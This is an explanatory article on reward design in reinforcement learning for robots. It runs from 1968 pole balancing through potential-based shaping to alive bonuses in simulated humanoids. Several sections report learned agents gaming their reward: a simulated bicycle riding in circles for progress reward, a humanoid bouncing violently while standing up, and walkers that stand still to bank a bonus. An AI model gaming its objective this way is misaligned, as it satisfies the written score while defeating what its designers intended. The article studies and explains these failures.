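# Rewarding Robots for Staying Upright: Reward Design and Unexpected Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning

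## How a reward turns random movement into learned behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying things and being scored, without being given the right movements. A designer writes a rule that scores what has just happened, the program tries many variations, and a learning procedure makes the variations that led to higher scores more likely. Robotics researchers use it for machines with legs. The older approach, which plans a movement from a hand-built model and then tracks it, takes a lot of tuning and works poorly when the robot is shoved or its motors differ from the model. A legged robot's score usually depends in part on staying upright, since a robot that has fallen can do little.

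### The vocabulary, on one robot

The Unitree G1 is a humanoid robot that is 1.32 metres tall, weighs 35 kilograms and has 23 motorised joints. In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained it in simulation to get up from the ground, a platform, a slope and a wall it was leaning on. The real robot then stood up in all 20 of their main trials.

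Fifty times a second, the robot's computer reads its sensors, which measure how fast the body is turning, how far it leans, and the position and speed of each joint. Together with the last command, these readings make up the *state*. Strictly, a state should hold everything about the past that matters for the future, and one set of readings doesn't, so Huang and colleagues also include the previous five, which help detect contact. The *action* is a list of 23 numbers, one per joint, each of which shifts that joint's target angle. A spring-like controller turns the gap between target and actual angle into torque. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action from the state, in this case a neural network.

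One attempt is an *episode*, which here lasts 500 steps, or ten seconds. Designers often add *termination*, which ends an episode early, usually because the robot has fallen. In pole balancing, the classic exercise, the episode ends when the pole tips past a set angle. Ending an episode at a fall would make little sense for Huang and colleagues, because their episodes begin with the robot already down.

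After every step the learner receives a *reward*, a single number. What the learning procedure tries to increase, though, is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, because an action can score well now and cause a fall half a second later. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once more for each step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

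Huang and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward two seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Suppose a robot earned 1 for every step on its feet and nothing after a fall. Falling after one second would give a return of 39.5, lasting the full ten seconds would give 99.3, and staying up forever would give 100. Rewards after the tenth second would therefore add almost nothing to the return measured from the first step.

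### The learning step

An untrained policy is useless, and random noise in its actions gets learning started. The policy outputs a bell curve, defined by a mean and a standard deviation, and the program draws the action from that curve at random. *Exploration* means trying actions to which the current policy gives a lower probability.

In an invented example simple enough to work by hand, a robot has one motor, at the ankle. At the start of each episode, its policy draws a single push from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step before it falls, without discounting, so the return is the number of steps. In three attempts, the policy draws pushes of +0.1, −0.1 and 0, and the robot stays up for 12, 6 and 9 steps, an average of 9.

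Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, derive a rule called the policy-gradient update. For the mean of a bell curve it comes to this:

change in mean = learning rate × (return − average return) × (push − mean) / variance

The last factor measures how quickly this push becomes more likely as the mean moves. The middle factor makes the mean move towards the push if the push did better than average, and away from it if it did worse. The variance is the standard deviation squared, here 0.01.

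| Push | Return | Return − average | (Push − mean) / variance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 12 | +3 | +10 | 30 |
| −0.1 | 6 | −3 | −10 | 30 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products average 20, so a learning rate of 0.001 moves the mean from 0 to +0.02. This small shift raises the chance of drawing a push of +0.1 or more from 16% to 21%, and the next batch of attempts starts from the new mean. The bad push contributed as much to the shift as the good one, because a poor result for −0.1 also moves the mean forward.

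Subtracting the average steadies the individual updates without changing the total here. With raw returns of 12, 6 and 9, the total is still +0.02 because the pushes sum to zero. But on its own, the −0.1 push with its raw return of 6 would have moved the mean to −0.06, towards the worst of the three pushes, because 6 is positive. With the average subtracted, the same attempt moves the mean to +0.03. Sutton and Barto show that, in general, such a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged but can greatly reduce how much updates vary.

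A real robot needs the same update on a larger scale. A neural network takes the state as input and outputs the mean. The update adjusts the network's weights, so a push can become more likely when the robot leans backwards and less likely when it leans forwards. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the return to expect from each state, and this estimate replaces the simple average. Three attempts would also be far too few, since a return of 12 may come more from a lucky start than from the push. Huang and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots at once and gathered 50 steps from each per round of learning, about 205,000 actions. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization, builds on the update above and limits how far one batch can shift the policy.

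### What exploration cannot reach

The formula uses only pushes that the robot actually made, so learning can strengthen only actions that exploration has already produced. A push of +0.5 might have kept the robot up for 500 steps, but no sampled push came near that value, so it had no influence on the update.

The same limit applied to the animals whose behaviour partly inspired reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto describe Edward Thorndike's 1898 experiments, in which cats shut in a box clawed at everything until they happened to hit the string or loop that opened the door. A cat that never touched it would have learned nothing from the food outside. Over repeated trials, escape times fell from, for example, 300 seconds to 6 or 7.

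The mean can often still reach a distant action over many updates, provided that each small move on the way brings a slightly higher return than the one before. This fails in two situations. If every push within reach gives the same return, then return minus average is zero on every line of the table, and the mean stays where it is apart from chance drift. Sutton and Barto cite Marvin Minsky's name for this, the plateau problem. The second situation is a *local optimum*, a behaviour that every small change makes worse, although a better behaviour exists. A robot kneeling with a straight back is a likely example. To stand, it has to lean, shift its weight and bring a foot forward, and it falls if it completes only part of that movement. For a small enough learning rate, the policy-gradient update improves the expected return on average, and under standard conditions it converges to a local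 optimum, which may not be the best behaviour.

A sequence of pushes is much harder to produce by chance than a single push. If getting up took ten pushes in a row of at least +0.1, each with a 16% chance, random draws would produce the whole sequence about once in a hundred million tries.

In the standing-up experiments, random noise alone rarely took the simulated G1 from lying on the ground to a stable kneel. Huang and colleagues therefore applied an upward force of 200 newtons, more than half the robot's weight, once its trunk was near vertical. They reduced the force by 20 newtons each time the head reached its target height by the end of an episode, until the robot rose unaided. Policies trained this way succeeded in 94% to nearly 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the terrain. Policies trained without the force succeeded only on the platform, where the robot did not have to start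 from a fully fallen position. When the researchers replaced the force with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, success from the wall and the slope stayed at zero. Every version included the reward for standing, but policies trained without the force rarely came close enough to standing to receive it.

### Measuring uprightness

A reward for staying upright needs a numerical measure of how upright the robot is. Two measures are in common use, and both start from the direction of gravity relative to the body, which the computer can work out using an inertial sensor in the torso.

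One measure of uprightness is the vertical component of an arrow of length 1 that points up along the torso. This equals the cosine of the tilt, so it is 1 when the torso is vertical and 0 when it is horizontal, and a designer can use it directly as a reward. Huang and colleagues use a version with a tolerance, in which the robot gets full reward from 0.99 upwards (a tilt of about 8 degrees or less) and the reward falls smoothly to about 0.05 for a horizontal torso.

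The other measure is a penalty based on the squared sine of the robot's tilt. If gravity is written as a vector of length 1 in the robot's own frame, this equals the sum of the squares of the two components that are horizontal when the robot is upright. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on training legged robots, gives the formula as a weight times ‖g_xy‖². *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026) penalises the same components to steady the body of a four-legged robot.

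| Tilt of the torso | Vertical part of the up direction (reward) | Horizontal part of gravity, squared (penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.117 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

Up to 90 degrees, the two measures carry the same information, since the penalty equals 1 minus the square of the cosine. Beyond 90 degrees they differ, and a robot that is fully upside down receives no penalty. This hardly matters where a fall ends the episode, but it would matter a good deal for a robot learning to get up. Near upright, both measures change little with tilt. A lean of 5 degrees lowers the reward by less than 0.01 on either, before multiplying by the designer's weight.

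Neither number depends on how high the torso is, so a robot kneeling or sitting on the floor with a straight back scores as perfectly upright. In the standing-up experiments, the researchers took a near-vertical trunk as a sign that the robot had managed to sit up on the ground but still had most of the task left. *TDMPBC* (2025), a paper on humanoid control, treats standing upright and lying fallen as a humanoid's only stable states, with upright scores of 1 and 0. This simplification may be adequate for walking tasks, but it leaves out stable kneeling and sitting.

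The usual remedy is to add a term for height. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) rewards both the body's orientation and its height, and Huang and colleagues reward a head height of at least one metre. The upright term is normally part of a *composite reward*, a weighted sum that may also include walking speed, effort, smoothness and an *alive bonus*, which is a constant reward for each step without a fall. The weights matter as much as the terms. *TDMPBC* describes the weight on upright posture in Isaac Lab, a widely used simulation toolkit, as extremely high, and notes that whether the robot falls can substantially change the final return.

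### Reward, behaviour and intention

A robot's reward, its learned behaviour and its designer's intention can differ. The reward is code that outputs a number. The learned behaviour is whatever the policy does after training. The designer's intention is what somebody hoped to see, and it appears nowhere in the program. Saying that a robot "learned to stand because it was rewarded for standing" obscures these differences.

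The same reward can lead to quite different behaviour, depending on how the learning procedure estimates returns. Huang and colleagues sorted their reward terms into four groups, each with its own critic to estimate returns. When they trained with the same reward terms and a single critic, the success rate was zero on every terrain.

Behaviour can also satisfy the main terms of a reward without doing what the designer intended. The researchers wanted the simulated G1 to stand up in a way a real robot could survive. Without a limit on the size of its actions, it learned to stand up but hit the ground violently and bounced, and on flat ground its motion scored more than three times worse on their measure of smoothness. Researchers use the term *specification gaming* when a policy scores well on the reward as written but fails to do what the designer meant.

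Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning but not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose. By that standard, an upright term in a walking task is suspect, because posture is a means of walking. Designers include it anyway because an untrained humanoid rewarded only for arriving somewhere would fall over in one way after another and get the same score each time. Sutton and Barto recognise this difficulty, but they prefer to put such hints into the critic's initial estimates rather than the reward. They also allow that a learner with limited time or information sometimes gets closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. In practice, they write, designing a reward is often an informal search by trial and error. The designer trains a policy, watches what it does,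 changes the reward and trains again, judging each result by criteria that the learner never receives.

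## 1968 to 1999: from a signal for falling to rewards for progress

Before designers weighed posture against speed and effort, researchers told learning programs only that an attempt had failed. The task was to balance a pole on a cart that runs along a short track. A hinge at the base lets the pole tip left or right, and at every time step the program pushes the cart one way or the other with a fixed force. The attempt fails when the pole tips too far or the cart hits the end of the track.

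Widrow and Smith's 1964 program learned to balance a pole, but according to Sutton and Barto, it needed a teacher who could already do so. In 1968, Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had a program learn the task without a teacher.

### BOXES

Michie and Chambers named their program BOXES after the way it stored what it had learned. Four numbers describe the cart and pole: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and the rate at which that angle changes. The program divided two of these ranges into five bands each and the other two into three each, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 boxes. Each box held one decision, left or right, so a complete policy was a list of 225 decisions. There are about 5 × 10⁶⁷ such lists, far too many to try in turn.

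The program improved its list as follows:

1. It ran the cart until failure. Whenever the cart and pole entered a box, it made the push stored there and noted the time.
2. After the failure, it worked out how long the run had lasted from each entry. If it had entered a box at steps 40 and 60 and the pole fell at step 100, that box's push earned lifetimes of 60 and 40.
3. It added these lifetimes to the box's record for that push, in which older runs counted for slightly less. Every box kept separate records for left and right.
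4. It compared the two records and stored the push with the longer average lifetime for the next run. Where a push had few trials behind it, the program mixed a target lifetime into the average, so that one unlucky run did not rule the push out.

This procedure contains no knowledge of poles. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, BOXES learned to keep the pole up for more than an hour.

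BOXES can penalise a good decision for a failure that an earlier one caused. Suppose the fatal push came at step 90, and by step 97 no push could have saved the pole. A sensible push at step 97 is still recorded with a lifetime of 3. Correcting that entry takes many more runs in which the same box leads to longer survival. Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. A failure follows a long sequence of decisions, and the failure signal does not show which of them caused it. BOXES also could not learn anything until the pole fell.

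### How a critic spreads the blame

In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used the same task and failure signal, and split the learner into two parts. One part chose the pushes, and the other, an early version of the critic, turned the rare failure signal into an evaluation at every step.

Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, later explained what this critic computes, using a slightly simplified rule. The critic holds one estimate for each region of states. When the system moves from one region to the next, the critic calculates an error:

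error = reward + γ × (estimate for the new region) − (estimate for the old region)

It then adjusts the old region's estimate to remove a fraction of that error. The reward is 0 on every step except the last, when it is −1. After a fall there is no new region, so 0 replaces the new region's estimate.

In an invented example, every run passes through regions A, B and C, and then the pole falls. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.95, and the critic corrects half of each error.

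| After fall number | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.11 | −0.48 | −0.88 |
| very many | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1 |

The first fall lowers only the estimate for C, the last region before the pole fell. On the second run, moving from B into C produces an error because C's estimate is now low, so B's estimate drops before the pole falls. On the third run the same thing happens to A, so the lower estimates spread back one region per fall.

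The part that chooses pushes uses these errors in place of the reward. A push that moves the pole from a safe region into a dangerous one immediately gets a negative signal, and a push from a dangerous region into a safer one gets a positive signal. If the program is in B after the third fall and tries a push that leads to a region with an estimate of 0, the error is 0 + 0.95 × 0 + 0.48 = +0.48. The push becomes more likely, although the task contains no positive reward. The 1983 program also kept a fading record of its recent choices, so each error adjusted several earlier pushes and blame reached them sooner than in the table.

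Barto, Sutton and Watkins report that when a program corrects an estimate, a mixture of actual reward and the estimate for the next region is often a more accurate target than the outcome of the whole run. A single run's outcome depends on chance at every later step, while the estimate for the next region summarises all earlier visits to it.

Selfridge, Sutton and Barto give some figures for this learner in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*. They divided the states into 162 regions, simulated 50 steps a second, and counted the task as learned once a run lasted 10,000 steps, or about 3.3 minutes. Learning typically took around 70 failed attempts.

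They also tried making the failures more informative by changing the task. On a track 2 metres long, the program needed more than 250 failures on average. When it first mastered a 4.8-metre track and then moved to 4, 3 and finally 2 metres, it needed 82 in all (64, 4, 9 and 5). Practising with a full-size pole before a shorter one also reduced the total, from 119 failures to 73. The third comparison is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. A program that already balanced the standard pole needed only 20 more failures to handle one ten times heavier, but its first training had taken 68. The total of 88 is slightly more than the 86 needed to learn the heavy pole from scratch. A graded series of tasks reduces the total number of failures when the easy task is much easier than the final one.

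One of their experiments used an early posture reward, although it discouraged keeping the pole upright. The program received a penalty, a tenth as large as the penalty for failure, for every moment the pole spent within 1 degree of vertical. It cut the time the pole spent there from 22% to 8% and went on balancing. A larger penalty reduced that time further but led to more failures, because the penalty for running into the end of the track was now smaller by comparison. In any reward with several terms, the effect of each term depends on its size relative to the others, so raising one makes the rest matter less.

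Selfridge and colleagues thought failure alone was too limited a signal because it can lead to the plateau problem. They proposed pursuing four goals in sequence: avoid failure, reduce the pole's average tilt, keep the pole still, and then do all of this with the least work. Weighting each goal would make the list similar to the composite rewards used for today's walking robots.

### One point per step, or one penalty per fall

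The 1983 learner received −1 at the fall. Another natural reward for the same task is +1 for every step before the fall, which is the alive bonus used in later walking tasks. With discounting, the two rewards are almost the same.

Take an attempt that lasts K steps before the fall. With +1 per step, the return is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴷ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴷ) / (1 − γ)

With a single −1 on the step after those K, it is −γᴷ. Writing B for the return from the bonus and P for the return from the penalty gives

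B = (1 + P) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95, this means B = 20 × (1 + P), so anything that raises one return raises the other. The formula only adds a constant and multiplies by a positive number, so it also holds for averages. Two policies whose attempts vary in length therefore rank in the same order under both rewards.

| Steps before the fall | Bonus, γ = 0.95 | Penalty, γ = 0.95 | Bonus, no discounting | Penalty, no discounting |
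|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.03 | −0.60 | 10 | −1 |
| 50 | 18.46 | −0.08 | 50 | −1 |
| never falls | 20 | 0 | no limit | 0 |

The last column shows where the equivalence fails. Without discounting, a fall at step 10 gives the same return of −1 as a fall at step 50. Early in training every attempt ends in a fall, so every return is −1 and return minus average is zero. A learner that relies on whole returns then has no signal to learn from.

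Without discounting, the two rewards can rank policies differently, because the penalty depends only on how often the robot falls, while the bonus depends on how long it stays up. For example, in episodes of at most 500 steps, one policy might fall after 10 steps half the time and last all 500 otherwise, while another always falls after 499. The first policy scores higher under the penalty, averaging −0.5 against −1, but the second scores higher under the bonus, averaging 499 against 255.

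A drawback of discounting is that distant falls barely affect the return. At 50 steps a second and γ = 0.95, a fall four seconds away contributes about −0.00004. A learner with such a short horizon can still balance for minutes, because if it always avoids the falls that threaten in the next second or so, it never reaches the later ones. This works for a pole, which can start to fall with little warning but can be corrected quickly. It would work less well for a robot that must slow down several seconds before reaching a step.

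According to the formula, a bonus of 1 per step in a composite reward has the same effect on the ranking of policies as a fall penalty of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A designer who replaces a bonus of 1 with a penalty of 1 therefore reduces the weight of falling, relative to the rest of the reward, by a factor of 20 or 100. The equivalence between bonus and penalty is exact only if nothing but a fall ends the episode. If there is a time limit, a robot still standing when it expires also stops receiving its bonus.

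Two rewards that rank policies alike can still produce different learning, because most critics start with estimates near 0. Under the penalty, 0 is the best possible value, so unvisited regions look safe, and a program that picks the push with the best estimate will explore them. The bonus makes 0 the worst possible value, so those regions look like an immediate fall and the program tends to stay with what it has already tried.

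### The bicycle that rode in circles

An untrained learner falls often but rarely reaches a distant place, so a reward given only on arrival may never come. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had a simulated rider learn to keep a bicycle upright while steering it to a goal 1,000 metres away.

At each step the program chose one of nine actions, each combining a push on the handlebars with a shift of the rider's weight. It learned by Sarsa(λ), a method that resembles the 1983 critic but keeps an estimate for each action in each state. This estimate, called a *Q-value*, predicts the return from taking that action in that state and then choosing actions as usual. As with the pole, a penalty for falling was enough to define the balancing task.

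Randløv and Alstrøm used *shaping*, an idea from behavioural psychology, to get the rider to the goal. To teach an animal something it would never do by chance, a trainer first rewards rough approximations. In reinforcement learning, the word now means adding rewards for intermediate progress. They rewarded the rider for moving closer to the goal and, at first, did not penalise it for moving away. The rider went in circles, collecting the reward on the part of each loop that led towards the goal.

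If the reward is 1 for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away, a loop 40 metres across earns 40. Riding all the way to the goal earns 1,000, once. After 25 loops, the circling rider has earned as much as one that reached the goal, and it can keep circling and earning more indefinitely.

This usual explanation holds if later rewards count almost fully, but it is less convincing if they are heavily discounted. The loop is about 126 metres long, so circling gives a reward of only 0.32 per metre ridden, compared with 1 for riding straight at the goal. If only the next few seconds matter, the learner would do better to ride straight. In that case the circles were probably a local optimum, because a steady turn is fairly stable, holding a straight course is harder, and there was no penalty for the half of the loop that led away from the goal. The mistake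 was the same either way, and later researchers treat the bicycle as a standard warning about what is now called specification gaming.

Learning was also slow. Matthew Cook writes in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* that an earlier reinforcement-learning program, apparently this one, took 1,700 practice rides to train and still could not ride in a straight line. His own controller, a network of two neurons, could steer a bicycle in a chosen direction.

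More recent work on bicycles keeps the reward for staying upright and changes the reward for direction. *CycleRL* (2026), which trains a controller in simulation for a real self-riding bicycle, gives a constant reward for every step the bicycle stays up. It adds separate rewards for matching a commanded speed and for keeping the heading error small. A circling bicycle points the right way for only a small part of each loop, so it receives less reward than one that holds its course. The paper still counts reward shaping among the engineering decisions left to the designer.

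### Rewards that cancel over a loop

The obvious fix for the bicycle is to subtract as much reward for each metre lost as it earns for each metre gained. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this kind of fix works for any task, and derived the exact form it must take when later rewards count for less.

The designer picks a function Φ, called a *potential*, which assigns a number to every state. It might be the negative of the distance to the goal, or the uprightness of the torso. Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

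F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original one. The theorem is that a policy which was best under the original reward is still best with F added, and the other way round.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards. Let an attempt pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

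The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as do +γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. After T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the attempt never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term, provided that Φ is bounded. If the attempt ends, the first term is zero because the designer sets Φ to zero for the final state. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the robot's starting state. Every policy's return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the order of the policies cannot change.

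For posture, let Φ be the cosine of the torso's tilt, which is 1 at vertical and 0.94 at 20 degrees. We can compare a reward based on Φ with one that adds points for each gain in uprightness but subtracts none for a loss. For simplicity, we assume each movement takes one step.

| Movement | Reward for gains only | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 20° to vertical | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.050 |
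| from vertical to 20° | 0 | −0.06 | −0.070 |
| staying vertical | 0 | 0 | −0.010 |
| staying at 20° | 0 | 0 | −0.009 |

Under the reward for gains, a robot that rocks back and forth earns 0.06 on every cycle, while one that stands still earns nothing. The circling bicycle earned reward in the same way. Under the potential-based reward without discounting, the rewards over each rocking cycle sum to zero.

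In the last column, a robot standing perfectly straight loses 0.01 on every step, which is part of the cancellation. A robot that starts at 20 degrees, straightens up and stays upright for ever receives 0.050 and then a long series of small deductions, for a total of −0.94. A robot that stays at 20 degrees also totals −0.94, as does one that rocks. Over a whole attempt, the potential-based term therefore does not favour good posture. It only rewards the robot earlier for movements that the original reward would have favoured later.

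Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, no other way of adding rewards is safe for every task. For example, if the robot earns 0.06 in extra reward for each cycle of rocking, one can always invent a task in which the useful behaviour earns only 0.05 in the same time, and the best policy will then be to rock. For a single task, this condition is stricter than necessary. Lowering the reward for an action that was already a mistake, for instance, doesn't change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

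The condition on final states is easy to get wrong in code. Suppose the episode ends when the robot tilts past 60 degrees, and the program still uses the cosine of the tilt there, which is 0.5. This leaves an extra γᵀ × 0.5 in the return. With γ = 0.99, that adds 0.30 for a fall after 50 steps but only 0.07 for a fall after 200. A term meant to keep the robot upright would then give it a small reward for falling early.

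Two earlier results are cases of the same formula. One is the equivalence of the bonus and the penalty. Suppose the fall penalty is 20, γ = 0.95, and Φ is −20 for every state in which the pole is up and 0 once it has fallen. The formula then adds 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = +1 to the reward on each step without a fall, and +20 on the step of the fall, which cancels the penalty. This leaves the alive bonus of 1 per step and nothing at the end.

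The other is the critic of 1983. Its error is the reward plus γ times the new estimate minus the old one, which is the original reward plus F with the critic's own estimates as the potential. That learner was already producing its own shaping rewards, from experience instead of a designer's guess. If the estimates were perfect, the best push in every state would have an expected error of 0 and every worse push would have a negative one, so a program could choose well by looking one step ahead.

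### Why the guarantee limits the benefit

If shaping leaves every policy's rank untouched, it must help, where it helps, by changing how the learner gets to a good policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, identified one way. Take a learner that receives F, and another that does not but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its Q-values. The first one's error is

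reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where a and a′ are the actions taken in s and s′. For the second, the two Φ terms sit inside its Q-values, and the error comes to the same number. Both learners therefore make the same corrections at every step. All the actions in a state carry the same added Φ, so a program that compares actions by the differences between their Q-values also behaves identically. Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the critic's initial estimates, and not into the reward, comes in this case to the same thing as potential-based shaping.

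A head start of this kind helps most when a program explores by following its estimates. It helps a policy-gradient update less, because adding F shifts the expected return of every policy by the same constant, so the direction of improvement and every local optimum stay the same. A robot stuck on its knees is just as stuck with a potential-based reward for uprightness as without one. Practical algorithms depart from this ideal because they cut returns short and estimate the rest with an imperfect critic. Early in training, a well-chosen potential can make up for some of the critic's errors, but this advantage should fade as the critic improves.

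Measurements on a humanoid robot fit this reasoning. Most earlier studies of potential-based shaping had used simple systems such as grid worlds, in which a program moves between the squares of a small board. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared ordinary shaping rewards with potential-based ones on a humanoid. The potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to scale, which makes them easier to tune.

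The theorem also explains that difference. An ordinary upright term adds the cosine of the tilt, times a weight, to the reward at every step. At γ = 0.99, standing vertical for ever then earns 6 more in total discounted reward than standing at 20 degrees if the weight is 1, and 60 more if the weight is 10. At some weight in that range, a walking robot starts to earn more by giving up speed to keep its back straight, and the designer has to find that weight. With a potential-based term, the long-run difference is 0 at any weight, which suits a designer who wants good posture only to help the robot walk. A designer who wants the robot to stay upright for its own sake, when the original reward doesn't include that preference, needs a term that changes which policy is best.

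## From 2012: the bonus for staying up and when it backfires

The alive bonus is the usual way to reward a simulated walker simply for staying up. In 2012, Yuval Tassa, Tom Erez and Emanuel Todorov described one of the figures on which researchers test it, a simulated human body with a torso, two legs and two arms. That year they also published MuJoCo, a physics program that computes how such bodies move. OpenAI later combined the body and the program in Humanoid, a task in Gym, its collection of ready-made learning tasks.

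### The reward of a simulated humanoid

The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the collection as Gymnasium, gives the goal of Humanoid as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. The reward for each step is

reward = 1.25 × forward speed + 5 − 0.1 × (sum of squared motor commands) − contact cost

The alive bonus is 5. TorchWM's *MuJoCo*, the documentation for a software package that builds the task, lists these settings. Farama Foundation's *mo humanoid* gives the same weights for speed and effort in a more recent version. The contact cost is 0.0000005 times the squared contact forces. An episode ends after 1,000 steps, or as soon as the torso's height leaves the range from 1 to 2 metres.

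The bonus is by far the largest term for a slow robot. Each of the 17 motors accepts a command between −0.4 and 0.4, so the penalty for effort is at most 0.27 per step. The reward for speed matches the bonus only at 4 metres per second, a running pace. A humanoid that stands still for the whole episode receives a total reward of nearly 5,000.

Although the bonus rewards staying up, its formula doesn't measure posture. A humanoid that bends forward or leans to one side keeps the full 5 as long as its torso stays above one metre. The designer decides which heights count as a fall. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises users to fit the height range to their own robot, and its example for a four-legged machine allows only 0.48 to 0.68 metres.

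Researchers still use this design. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) gives a simulated rat a reward of 0.2 for each step it stays up and puts a weight of 0.8 on matching a target speed. The episode ends if the trunk or upper limbs touch the ground, or if the body rolls or pitches past 45 degrees. According to the paper, the bonus discourages early termination "without shaping behavior". This is true within a single step, where every action that keeps the rat up earns the same 0.2. But over a whole episode, a constant bonus can change behaviour a great deal, because the total grows with every step the rat stays up.

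### Diving, standing and walking

In an invented example, the reward is forward speed plus a bonus b for each step, with no penalty for effort, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

| Behaviour | Steps | Speed | Return, b = 0 | Return, b = 1 | Return, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dive forward | 20 | 3 | 60 | 80 | 160 |
| Shaky walk | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 150 | 550 |
| Stand still | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
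| Good gait | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The good gait scores highest in every column, so a learner that could compare all four behaviours would choose it whatever the bonus. But a learner that starts with an untrained policy is likely to find the other three long before the good gait.

Without a bonus, the dive beats the shaky walk. A robot that topples forward can raise its return by lunging harder, while its first clumsy attempts at walking lower it. Any bonus above 0.125 makes the shaky walk better than the dive, but standing still beats the shaky walk at any bonus above 0.056, so no bonus makes the shaky walk the best of the three early behaviours. The bonus changes where the learner is likely to get stuck, which is some improvement because a standing robot can at least go on to try a step.

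The larger the bonus, the more reward a robot loses by falling when it tries to walk. Suppose a robot that can already stand tries a gait at speed 1, and the attempt either lasts the full 1,000 steps or ends in a fall at step 100. Without a bonus, the gait earns more than standing even if the robot falls every time. With b = 1, it earns more on average only if the robot falls in fewer than 56% of attempts, and with b = 5 the limit drops to 19%. New gaits are the most likely to end in a fall, so a robot with a large bonus may stop trying to walk before it has learned to do it safely.

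The table adds up rewards without discounting, as benchmark scores do. Discounting favours the dive, because its rewards come early. With γ = 0.99 and no bonus, the dive's return drops from 60 to 55 and the good gait's from 1,000 to 100. The shaky walk then needs a bonus of about 0.5, rather than 0.125, to overtake the dive.

### Experiments on the size of the bonus

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on Walker2D, a two-legged figure that moves only in a vertical plane. They used the PyBullet simulator, whose default reward combines forward speed and the bonus with penalties for effort, unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits. For each bonus they trained ten policies with TD3, an actor-critic method, then scored them all without the bonus to make the comparison fair. The default bonus of 1 produced clearly higher scores than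 0 or 5. With no bonus the figure fell forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never stepped forward. Both failures from the invented example therefore occurred, although testing one body with three values isn't enough to determine at what bonus each failure begins.

The way a policy controls the joints also affects how likely it is to learn to stand still rather than move. A policy that outputs torques usually has to keep adjusting them to stay up. If it outputs target angles, as on the Unitree G1, one fixed set of angles can hold a standing pose for a whole episode. Reda and colleagues found that policies with target angles got stuck in this pose more often, and that the problem was worst in Walker2D. To overcome it, they started Walker2D from a wider range of poses for the first 180,000 steps of training and then went back to the usual start.

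*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) subtracts the bonus during training. Its policies compute each motor command as a weighted sum of sensor readings. The program runs one episode with a random change added to the weights and another with the same change subtracted. It then moves the weights in the direction that gave the higher return, averaged over many pairs. Reda and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that the bonus can trap certain algorithms in a local optimum. Random search is plausibly one of them, because it keeps each policy fixed for a whole episode and scores it only by the total reward. A stable pose therefore collects the full bonus every time, while most changes that make the figure move also make it fall.

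Mania and colleagues used their method to find Humanoid policies with average returns above 11,500, the highest published at the time. Half of 100 training runs reached a return of 6,000 within 21 minutes on one machine. Standing still for the full episode would already earn 5,000 of that, so the threshold is less demanding than it sounds.

They also observed that termination made learning less stable as a policy improved. A small change to a good policy could make the humanoid fall early and lose most of its return, so returns varied more and more as training went on. Without a correction for this variation, the updates at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

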